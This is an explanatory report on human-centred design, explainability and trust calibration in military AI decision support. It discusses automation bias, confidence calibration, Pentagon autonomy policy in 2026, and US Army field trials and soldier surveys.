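# Human-centred design and explainability in military AI, and their limits

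## What does it mean to fit military AI to the soldier?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone footage, steer uncrewed vehicles and recommend actions to soldiers and commanders. In most of these uses, a person must still decide how much to rely on the machine's output. Two ideas guide much of the effort to help that person. Human-centred design means designing a system around the tasks, habits and limits of its users, and testing it with them. Explainability means giving users information about why the system produced an output.

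In an invented example, a soldier watches a road on a tablet through a drone's camera. A vehicle appears, and the software labels it as probably hostile. The screen shows a confidence of 0.9 and highlights the rear of the vehicle as the part of the image that most influenced the label. The soldier has 12 seconds to accept or reject the label. If the soldier accepts it, a weapon crew receives the vehicle as a target.

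Before a soldier sees an AI system's advice, other people have decided whether it appears in the soldier's everyday map application or in a separate program with its own symbols and buttons. This choice matters, because software that fits poorly is hard to use. US Army units interviewed for *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that they still struggle with ill-fitting versions of the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application for phones and tablets. Other people have also decided how much the machine does alone. It could draw a box around anything that moves, name the object, recommend a response, or act on its own finding. A design with adjustable autonomy lets the operator or the system change how much the machine does alone during use.

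Fitting the AI to the soldier also means setting the level of risk that triggers an alert. If *p* is the model's confidence that a vehicle is hostile, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of missing a hostile vehicle, then staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M* and raising an alert has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. An alert is therefore worth raising once *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). A commander who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should want alerts above 0.1, while one who thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss should want them only above 0.9. Their soldiers could therefore see very different alerts from the same model.

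The designers also chose which reasons to show. In this case they gave the soldier a number and a highlighted patch, but they could have given a written sentence, a set of similar past images, or nothing.

### Fitting the equipment to the person

The international reference text on human-centred design is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023), sets out a process in which designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, evaluate the design with them, and repeat. The goal is usability, which the standard defines as specified users being able to reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness includes the accuracy of the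 result, so a tablet that soldiers like and can work quickly still fails this definition if it leads them to accept wrong labels. Because the definition is tied to a context of use, passing a test in daylight on a training ground shows only that the tablet is usable in those conditions.

The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" to cover effects on people other than the user. Read literally, the term includes whoever is in the vehicle. Military writing tends to use a narrower term, "soldier-centred design", to refer to design for the person holding the device.

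The older assumption was that soldiers adapt to their equipment. Engineers delivered a radio or a sight, and training made up for any poor fit with the user. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *The Soldier's Network* (2014), an article on a defence contractor's website, called instead for equipment that can adapt to soldiers and their conditions, designed with soldiers' feedback from the start. The U.S. Army's *Keeping design on target* argues that technology advances quickly while people's physical and cognitive abilities stay much the same, so the device is what can change. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, is a wartime example of starting from the user. According to CSIS, it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up so that soldiers in the Donbas could see what was in front of them, and applications were added one by one as the war required.

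Designing AI around soldiers does not free them from adapting to it as fully as its advocates suggest. *Putting the soldier at the centre of AI design*, a Shephard Media article sponsored by the computer maker Systel, says that soldiers once had to conform to systems and that systems will now conform to soldiers. Yet it also says that training soldiers to adapt to a data-driven future is vital. It quotes Doug Matty, then director for US Army AI capabilities, who explains that a screen showing everything would be too cluttered for anyone to take in, so the AI tracks all the possibilities and makes recommendations. This spares the soldier's attention but hides some of the information the soldier could have used to check the recommendations, a drawback the article does not mention. These articles come from vendors and the Army's own engineers, and they describe an aim without measuring whether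 soldiers decide better as a result.

### Who makes the decision

The tablet in the invented case is a decision support system, software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. A report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these systems in much the same way, as computerized tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions.

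An autonomous weapon takes over the decision itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the US definition depends on the human operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction between the two categories depends on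 who judges the target.

A small change to the tablet could turn it from decision support into part of an autonomous weapon. As described, nothing happens to the vehicle unless the soldier accepts. Suppose instead that the system treats 12 seconds of silence as consent and a linked weapon then fires. The soldier can still override it, but the system now selects and engages targets without further input, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The model, the confidence score and the highlighted patch are still the same. This is one reason SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, seems right to recommend that policy on AI decision support borrow from the longer debate on autonomous weapons, especially on human-machine interaction and oversight. SIPRI adds that decision support raises issues of its own.

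Armed forces often describe such arrangements as human-machine teaming. In its plain sense, the term means dividing a military task between people and machines that act on each other's outputs. Many writers define it more strictly. In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) adopt a definition under which team members depend on each other, shift roles during the task, communicate in both directions and share an understanding of the situation. They apply it to a case familiar from recent wars, in which an operator flies a drone, image-recognition software identifies a target, and artillery destroys it. This case fits the British defence ministry's description of teaming, which requires only the effective integration of people, AI and robotics, but it has none of the features in the stricter definition. Rickli and colleagues place Project Maven, the Pentagon's software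 for flagging objects in surveillance footage, somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. A human-factors expert they interviewed doubted that a sociological standard for human teams is worth applying to machines.

The hypothetical tablet is at the tool end of the range between tool and teammate, because the soldier acts on the model's output but the model doesn't use the soldier's answer. Which word people use has some practical effect, since they expect to trust a teammate but only need a tool to work.

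### Explaining one output, and knowing when the system works

An explanation, such as the highlighted patch, is information given to a user about why a system produced a particular output. The patch is faithful to the extent that it shows what determined the label, but a patch can look sensible without being faithful.

Transparency is a wider term. In human factors research, which studies how people interact with equipment, it means how much a display shows of a system's plans, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a set of Pentagon-funded experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanies soldiers on foot. The mule's display could show its current goal (return to base), its priority (save time) and the extra fuel this would use. Participants understood the robot best when they could see its intent, its logic and the likely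 outcome. Adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's own steps from input to output. A person can trace a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, by hand. Nobody can do this with the deep neural networks that usually classify images, so their developers add explanations from outside the model.

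All three terms can hide the difference between explaining one output and showing when the system tends to be right, and that difference matters a great deal to the soldier. Konaev and colleagues define explainability as a system's ability to explain its rationale, set out its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The highlighted patch does at most the first, and only for one picture. The soldier also needs to know whether the labels tend to be right in this kind of road, weather and traffic.

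A hypothetical example shows how far a model's stated confidence can be from its actual rate of being right. Suppose the developers tested the model on images in which half of the vehicles were hostile, and that it was well calibrated there, meaning that the two rates matched. Nine in ten of the vehicles it scored at 0.9 were hostile. Since hostile and harmless vehicles were equally common in the test, a hostile vehicle was nine times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.9. Now suppose a soldier uses the tablet on a road where only one vehicle in 20 is hostile, and that both kinds look just as they did in the test. The odds that a vehicle is hostile are 1 to 19 before the model scores it and 9 to 19 after a score of 0.9, which is a probability of 9/28, or about 0.32. If nobody has adjusted the model, the screen still shows 0.9, and roughly two out of three of these alerts are wrong.

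The highlighted patch would be the same on both roads. It might even be perfectly faithful, since the score really was based on the rear of the vehicle. But the system's fit to its surroundings has changed, and the soldier can learn that only from another source, such as a briefing, a record of recent errors or a warning that conditions have shifted. The soldier lacks knowledge of the system's operating limits, which are the conditions in which testing has shown it to perform acceptably.

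Real systems fail in this way too. Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognized pedestrians very accurately in simulations but performed poorly when people behaved unexpectedly, for instance by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), treat the two kinds of knowledge separately. They require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and training that teaches operators the system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions.

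### Two opposite errors

A soldier with a tablet can go wrong by relying on it too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice, or treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, when the available evidence shows otherwise. Researchers divide it into errors of commission and errors of omission. A soldier makes an error of commission by accepting the tablet's hostile label while the video plainly shows a family unloading furniture. In an error of omission, the soldier misses an armed vehicle in full view because no alert appears.

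In one experiment that Konaev and colleagues summarize, 25 pilots in a flight simulator received an automated engine fire alert while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55 percent of the automation failures that no alert announced, such as a wrongly loaded altitude, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The sample is small, and a fire warning calls for a fast response whatever its source, so the 100 percent shutdown rate may overstate how readily people follow less urgent advice. Most such research also concerns older automation that follows fixed rules. Konaev and colleagues think machine learning could lead people either to defer to a system too complex to question or to reject one they do not understand.

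Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgement. People often prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. This seems to be partly because users tend to expect the software to perform very well at first, and after seeing it fail they lose more confidence in it than the failure warrants, especially if the failure comes early. The same soldier can make both errors in one day by accepting a wrong label and then, after discovering the mistake, rejecting a correct one.

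"More trust" is a poor goal for a designer. Konaev and colleagues use "trust" to mean a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. They want this attitude to match what the system can do at a particular time and in a particular context. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A soldier can have an accurate overall opinion of the tablet and still rely on it badly, because if 80 of 100 alerts are correct, a soldier who knows this still does not know which 20 are wrong.

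| What the soldier does | Correct alerts accepted (of 80) | Wrong alerts rejected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every alert | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 alerts, chosen at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts 80 alerts, after telling most good ones from bad | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Rejects every alert | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The soldiers in the second and third rows accept alerts equally often, and a survey might well find that they trust the tablet equally, but one makes 32 mistakes and the other makes 10. The table counts all mistakes equally, but no commander would, because wrongly accepting an alert can kill civilians and wrongly rejecting one can get the soldier's own unit killed.

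Persuading the second soldier to trust the tablet completely would improve their decisions only to the level in the first row, and only while 80 percent of the alerts are correct. On the road where about 32 in 100 alerts are correct, a soldier who accepts every alert makes about 32 right decisions, while one who ignores them all makes about 68.

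## How did this become the usual approach, and how widely is it followed?

Engineers were designing military equipment to suit its operators long before it included AI. During the Second World War, psychologists traced some aircraft crashes to cockpit controls that were easy to confuse, and human-factors engineering grew partly out of that work. Autonomous machines changed the problem because the person no longer works the controls. In a U.S. Army profile, the psychologist Jessie Chen, who joined the Army Research Laboratory in 2003, says that the human "becomes a supervisor rather than an operator". She cites incidents with Tesla and Uber cars in which the human supervisors stopped paying attention and intervened too late.

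In 2014 Chen and colleagues created the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency framework, a guide to designing displays that help a supervisor understand a machine's intent, reasoning and future plans. Research groups in Germany, Australia and Israel have used it. The Army's research laboratory made human-autonomy teaming one of its main research programmes, and the Army's Next-Generation Combat Vehicle programme adopted one of the laboratory's transparent interface designs. This information comes from the Army's account of its own work, which includes no data on whether crews make better decisions with that interface.

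The same concern was appearing in weapons policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the possible causes of unintended attacks, alongside malfunctions, coding errors and cyberattacks.

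In 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited proposals for a large programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for bidders that August, argued that users would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme had the same three aims that make up Konaev and colleagues' definition of explainability, so from the start it was meant to do much more than highlight part of a picture.

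However, the users in the plan's two test problems both have time to read explanations, and the plan did not include anyone with only 12 seconds to decide. In one problem, an analyst searches a huge collection of images and video and uses the explanations to choose which finds to report or pursue. In the other, an operator reads an explanation of a drone's behaviour in an after-action review, then decides which tasks to give it next time.

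The plan also leaned towards engineering. DARPA expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million per team each year, and one team to work on the psychology of explanation. Each of the building teams still had to include specialists in human-computer interaction, and DARPA planned to test whether explanations improved people's decisions as well as whether people liked them.

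### How much research was about trust?

It is harder to establish how common this emphasis was across the US military. The most useful public count comes from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Konaev and colleagues' *Trusted Partners* in 2021. Its researchers counted how many descriptions of autonomy and AI research in the Defense Department's science and technology programme contained the word "trust". The word appeared in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 percent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 percent).

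CSET found that developers had mostly tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more transparent, explainable and reliable. It suggests they did so because technology had moved faster than research on how people work with it, and because trust is hard to define and harder to measure. One example is an Army plan for supply convoys that mix crewed and uncrewed trucks. Soldiers in the convoy need to know what an uncrewed truck will do when it meets an obstacle, so the engineering solution is a system that can answer "what-if" questions and explain its behaviour.

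This leaves out the variation among users and situations. People tend to over-trust a machine's recommendations under high stress, for instance, and units differ in their attitudes to technology. A display that produces appropriate trust in one crew may not do so after half the crew has changed, or on a different mission. In the summary of its brief, CSET calls technical improvements necessary but not sufficient, and asks for more experiments under operational conditions.

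The word count is a rough measure of how much research addressed trust. A project on operators' workload could teach a lot about reliance without using the word "trust" in its description, and a project whose description mentions trust may not measure it. CSET also describes work that paid serious attention to the people using AI. In DARPA's Squad X experiments in early 2019, which paired infantry squads with uncrewed ground and air vehicles, a main lesson was to include the AI in planning and rehearsal so that soldiers could "wrestle with how to trust AI". The count is good evidence that few projects described trust as part of their subject, but weaker evidence that explainability dominated, because it does not measure how many projects worked on explanation.

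### What official texts require

Official texts rarely require a system to explain a particular output to its user. More often they require that somebody understthe system, developers document it, users train on it and testers check it.

The main American texts are the Defense Department's five AI principles of 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy, which Carter first issued and the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states later endorsed it. In 2021, NATO adopted AI principles and the Red Cross published its position on autonomous weapons. Britain set out its defence AI policy in 2022.

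| Text | What people must be able to understand | Who must understand it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI principles (2020) | The technology, how developers made it and how it operates | "Relevant personnel" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The interface | Trained operators |
| | The technologies and data sources | "Relevant personnel" |
| Political Declaration (2023) | The system's capabilities and limitations | People who use it or approve its use |
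| British defence AI policy (2022) | AI systems "and their outputs" | "Relevant individuals" |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI applications | Not specified |
| Red Cross position (2021) | The effects of an autonomous weapon | Not specified |

The British policy comes closest to a duty to explain individual outputs. It also calls for designers to include mechanisms that help people understand the system, although these need not appear on the operator's screen. NATO names "explainability and traceability" as one of its six principles, but asks only that applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its proposal concerns what the weapon will do rather than why a model gave a vehicle a particular label.

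For the invented tablet, traceability would mean a record of the model's training images and of later changes to the model. User training would mean a course on the conditions in which the tablet mislabels vehicles, and testing would mean trials on roads like the one the soldier is watching. A unit could have these measures without the highlighted patch, or the reverse. The Political Declaration asks states to train users partly to reduce the risk of automation bias, which is the soldier's problem here.

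Directive 3000.09 focuses mainly on testing and review. It sets testing requirements and, according to the summary of the U.S. Department of Defense text, requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, says that senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for a specific exemption.

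But the directive covers weapons, and much of the military AI that advises people is not part of a weapon. If the tablet only labels vehicles for a soldier, it can fall outside these rules even when the label leads to an attack. CSIS argues that this boundary is out of date and the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right at least for testing, since a wrong label can be as deadly when a person passes it on as when a machine does.

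The texts are also vague about how much a human must do. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, collects the wording. Britain's 2024 rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and its wider policy for "meaningful human control", while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. None of these phrases makes clear whether a soldier who presses "accept" after four seconds has exercised enough judgement.

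### American policy in 2026

American policy has moved towards speed during 2026, and its newest documents put little emphasis on explanation. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy omits any mention of ethical use and redefines "responsible AI" mainly as a rejection of models with ideological tuning. The strategy also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

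Defense One adds that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's preference for "meaningful human control". The American standard, set out in the directive, is actually appropriate human judgement, but the point about continuity holds because leaving a rule out of a strategy does not repeal it.

In June the president signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the words "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparency". It requires testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and to develop a curriculum on what current AI can and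 cannot do.

In principle, this addresses part of what the soldier on the road was missing. It helps only if the test conditions resemble those on the road and somebody passes the results on to the soldier, and the memorandum is too general to ensure either.

It is partly unclear which requirements remain in force. The memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. Public documents do not show whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Until it does, the 2023 directive remains in force, including its rules on testing, senior review, interfaces and training.

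The 2020 principles still apply to AI in weapons for as long as the 2023 directive is in force, because the directive requires such AI to be consistent with them. Their status elsewhere is less clear. An undated Department of the Air Force web page lists the Defense Department's plan for implementing responsible AI "guided by ethical principles", but the page may be out of date, and the June memorandum directs agencies to revise all their relevant guidance to match it.

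The prospect of a quick rewrite worried some in Congress. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from the recommendations of decision support systems. He was concerned that faster fielding would shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to use their judgement.

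In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not guarantee this, because it allows senior officials to approve fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the update was less of a concern because the military will want reliable weapons. He still thought that Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

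According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it leaves undefined. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. A separate provision, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notice when the department waives the directive's requirements. In late October, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was considering at least some safeguards while Hegseth pushed for faster adoption of drones and AI.

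The Pentagon is creating a new command for drones and robots. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The memo's milestones include one measure about people, which was to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December.

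### What the Air Force thinks trust requires

In and around the US Air Force, much of the recent discussion about trust in AI concerns agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported in September that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents "will require new doctrine, training, and permissions". These are changes to the organization that uses the agents, covering what it teaches about using them, how people practise with them, and what an agent may do without approval.

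Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, similarly argued that simulations and exercises will be the key to operators' trust in the uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours starting with narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results of such tasks should look like, and so can check them. They can do this without any explanation from the machine, as long as they have time and the task stays within their own experience.

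Vendors go further. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when a threat leaves only seconds to respond. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt based that trust on knowing that the weapon will destroy the drone and save scarce interceptors. He also wanted humans to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Epirus has an obvious interest in this view, but a crew can at least gain confidence from a weapon's past performance before an attack.

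Explainability still has institutional support, which its critics attribute to bureaucratic incentives. A commentary in War on the Rocks predicts that if lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers define trust for the Pentagon, they will build it around explainability and human-in-the-loop assurance. It calls these goals important but expects the resulting investments to do more for assigning blame than for winning wars, and to keep adoption low. So far, the January strategy and June memorandum have moved in the opposite direction from this forecast.

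### Fielded products and other countries

Stated policy and research programmes are much easier to observe than products. At least one laboratory design, the combat vehicle interface, reached an Army vehicle programme, and Ukraine's Delta shows that wartime developers can start from users' needs. But some American units still struggle with versions of their map application that are poorly suited to their needs. No public survey shows how many fielded military AI systems explain their outputs, or how many developers tested the explanations with soldiers before delivery.

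The way the Pentagon now buys AI makes it harder to assume that designers studied the military users first. The January strategy makes general-purpose models, including xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, available to department personnel, and the White House wants the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Companies designed these models for the general public. The memorandum says that the chosen technology should be optimized for its intended use, and a service can still build a suitable interface around a commercial model. But this reverses the order in the ISO standard, which starts with the users and their tasks.

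The language of understanding and human oversight is well established among American allies, as the British and NATO texts show. China's public position overlaps with it only in part. In a 2021 paper for United Nations talks on weapons, China urged states to keep weapon systems under human control and to make military AI more secure, reliable and controllable. This position is closer to the wording of the June memorandum than to a programme of explaining outputs to soldiers.

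A diplomatic paper is poor evidence of what the Chinese military does, and American descriptions are not much better. The memorandum states that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and speakers at the September conference warned of reckless enemy agents. Neither the memorandum nor the speeches included evidence for these claims, and both promoted faster American adoption. Little is known outside China about what a Chinese drone operator sees on the screen or whether anyone tested it with operators first.

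## How are tools, interfaces and autonomy shaped around soldiers?

To shape an AI system around soldiers, designers watch how soldiers do a job now, let them try early versions of the new equipment, change the design, and then test it in larger, more demanding exercises. The US Army has published accounts of all these steps, many written by its own staff.

### From watching the task to the field exercise

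Design work starts with how soldiers do the job today. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, writes that a soldier with a small drone has to watch its video feed for long periods while searching a large area. That description suggests what to automate, but observers may also notice problems that soldiers would not think to mention. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how researchers from an Army armaments laboratory spent a month with soldiers receiving AI-enabled equipment. The researchers clipped cameras and audio recorders to the soldiers' uniforms and recorded from before the first training session until after the mock battles.

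The next step is a soldier touchpoint, where soldiers try equipment still in development and tell its designers what they think. *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes* (Bortot, 2026) describes a very early one. In February 2026, 13 soldiers spent five days at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, with prototypes of a long-range sensor called FALCONS. They first handled the grips of the sensor that FALCONS will replace, for comparison. Engineering psychologists then recorded what the soldiers said and did as they tried the prototypes' grips, buttons, eyepieces and screens.

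FALCONS will eventually use AI to detect and recognize targets, but the feedback Bortot reports covers only the physical design and the basic screens. This focus makes sense at such an early stage, when moving a button is still easy, but it means the event could not show how soldiers would handle a false detection. The organizers also concluded that later touchpoints needed fire support specialists and cavalry scouts, who will use the sensor, to judge whether the screens make sense in their work.

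Some touchpoints last much longer. FedScoop reports that the Army sent a "platoon of robots" to Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers trained with them daily for six weeks. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran six successive events with 114 soldiers in all, including a table-top war game, mock battles, a virtual environment and live fire. The researchers built the virtual environment partly from errors that people and machines made in the war game and mock battles, so the later test included problems nobody had planned for.

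The live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could align its sights and finish a round of practice. The soldiers experienced the hardware and software as one weapon, and a laboratory study of the software alone would have missed these problems.

Redesign can extend beyond the interface to the data systems beneath it. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype links commanders, sensors and guns through shared software. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that ten months of feedback and data from two divisions informed the Army's decision to establish a common data layer beneath the applications.

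The 4th Infantry Division, one of the two, increased the difficulty gradually. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that its first exercise, in September 2025, used one gun. The second, in November, used three and introduced AI target recognition. The division had spent the previous week training the models to recognize old vehicles it uses for target practice. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the system could identify one target well and the next challenge was to tell several apart. When the model was "very highly confident" that it had found a tank, a person looked at the result and continued the targeting process. Ellis expected AI to make the division faster but could not say by how much. Recognizing wrecks on a familiar range is a narrow test, because an enemy's tanks will be elsewhere and probably camouflaged.

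After five of these exercises, the division ran a full-scale rehearsal called Ivy Mass. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes it as the last step in reducing risk before a major experiment at Fort Irwin, California. There, in the summer of 2026, soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings across a training area of 1,000 square miles. Some temporarily lost access to parts of the system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During recent testing, monitoring software had also quarantined an application that was behaving unusually. A unit that depends on its tablets needs a way to keep working through both kinds of interruption, and designers are unlikely to learn from a five-day touchpoint whether it has one.

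### What soldiers asked for

The same armaments laboratory asked more than 130 soldiers what they wanted from autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected the answers between December 2023 and September 2024, in person after exercises and online. Most of the soldiers were American. The researchers used four questionnaires:

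- 88 people answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons.
- 140 people rated statements about robots on the battlefield, which did not have to be armed.
- 22 people said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output.
- 10 people tried out a similar questionnaire that compared two rules for opening fire.

Soldiers' opinions about lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using one to letting the AI identify, target and attack by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them. They expected the weapons to make their units more lethal and reduce their workload, but did not see the weapons as teammates.

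*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports that soldiers wanted to be able to control a weapon at every step from detection to attack, and above all to stop it in an emergency. One soldier advised the engineers, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The soldiers' requests included kill switches, self-destruct mechanisms and a display of the system's status.

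They also worried that all this control would be a burden. They most often asked for something simple and reliable that would not slow the unit down. They wanted to control the weapon's lethality without much extra work. They doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle, and they didn't want screens that overloaded their senses. Many of the answers also implied that someone would have to stay near an AI weapon and watch it more closely than an ordinary one, which would use up some of the labour the weapon was supposed to save.

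An emergency stop gives the soldier some control with little burden, because it takes no effort until it is needed, but it works only if the soldier notices the problem in time. Experiments on automation give reasons to doubt that soldiers will do so reliably.

The soldiers asked for explanations, including how a weapon tells friend from foe. They also wanted evidence of its operating limits: how accurate it was, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and what independent testers had found in difficult conditions.

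The survey is a better guide to what soldiers worry about than to how a particular system should work, because most of the questions concerned weapons in general. Mezzacappa and colleagues say that future surveys should cover specific systems, after soldiers have used or at least seen them. They also found some of the questions hard to read and wanted a clearer distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. When the researchers checked which answers to the laboratory's separate trust questionnaire tended to go together, the pattern suggested that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust.

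### Putting AI inside a familiar map

The invented soldier's tablet closely resembles a system the Army tried out at Fort Irwin in 2025, during the Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiment. Lafontaine describes small drones with aided target recognition, software that finds possible targets in the video. A person then decides what to do about them. Soldiers direct the drone through the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK), a map application many already use. The drone takes off, flies to the area, searches it and sends back its detections, which appear on the map.

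The Army used ATAK and an existing soldier-worn device, Nett Warrior, to avoid issuing more software and hardware. This should also save training time, since soldiers already know how to move around the map and read its symbols. The choice fits the survey respondents' wish for a single platform for flying, targeting and firing, such as ATAK. The Army has taken a similar approach with COA-GPT, an experimental AI planning tool. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), officers can tell the AI what they intend by drawing on a shared map.

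Familiar tools could plausibly reduce training and workload, but these accounts include no measurements of either. A familiar tool can also be a poor one, and some units complained to CSIS about ill-fitting versions of ATAK.

More seriously, an old display can hide how uncertain the new information is. Soldiers are used to maps on which a symbol means that something is there. A friendly unit's symbol usually comes from that unit's own position report. If the AI adds a hostile vehicle in the same style, the two symbols look equally certain, even though the vehicle's position is a statistical estimate and there may be no vehicle there.

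Army Research Laboratory scientists, writing in the Pentagon technical journal DSIAC (2020), described a problem with rifle sights and head-up displays that draw a box around each threat. Such a display has only two states, threat or no threat, so a person with an estimated 55 percent chance of being a threat can look the same as one with a 95 percent chance. If the estimate hovers around the cut-off, the box flickers on and off and distracts the soldier from everything else.

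They recommended a soft glow that covers the target and brightens gradually as the model's certainty rises. They argued against printing a percentage beside the target, because the soldier would have to read the number and connect it to the right object. Their recommendation rests mostly on general research into vision and attention. They also cite radiology, where software that draws hard-edged marks on scans has brought very little net gain in finding tumours.

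*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing, on a tactical map, the probability that an AI had identified a target correctly. One was a label that always displayed the number, and the other was a dot that revealed the details only when the user hovered over it. Users understood the situation better with the label, partly because everyone who looked at the map saw the probabilities. The sample was small, and the experimenters paused the simulated battle to ask their questions.

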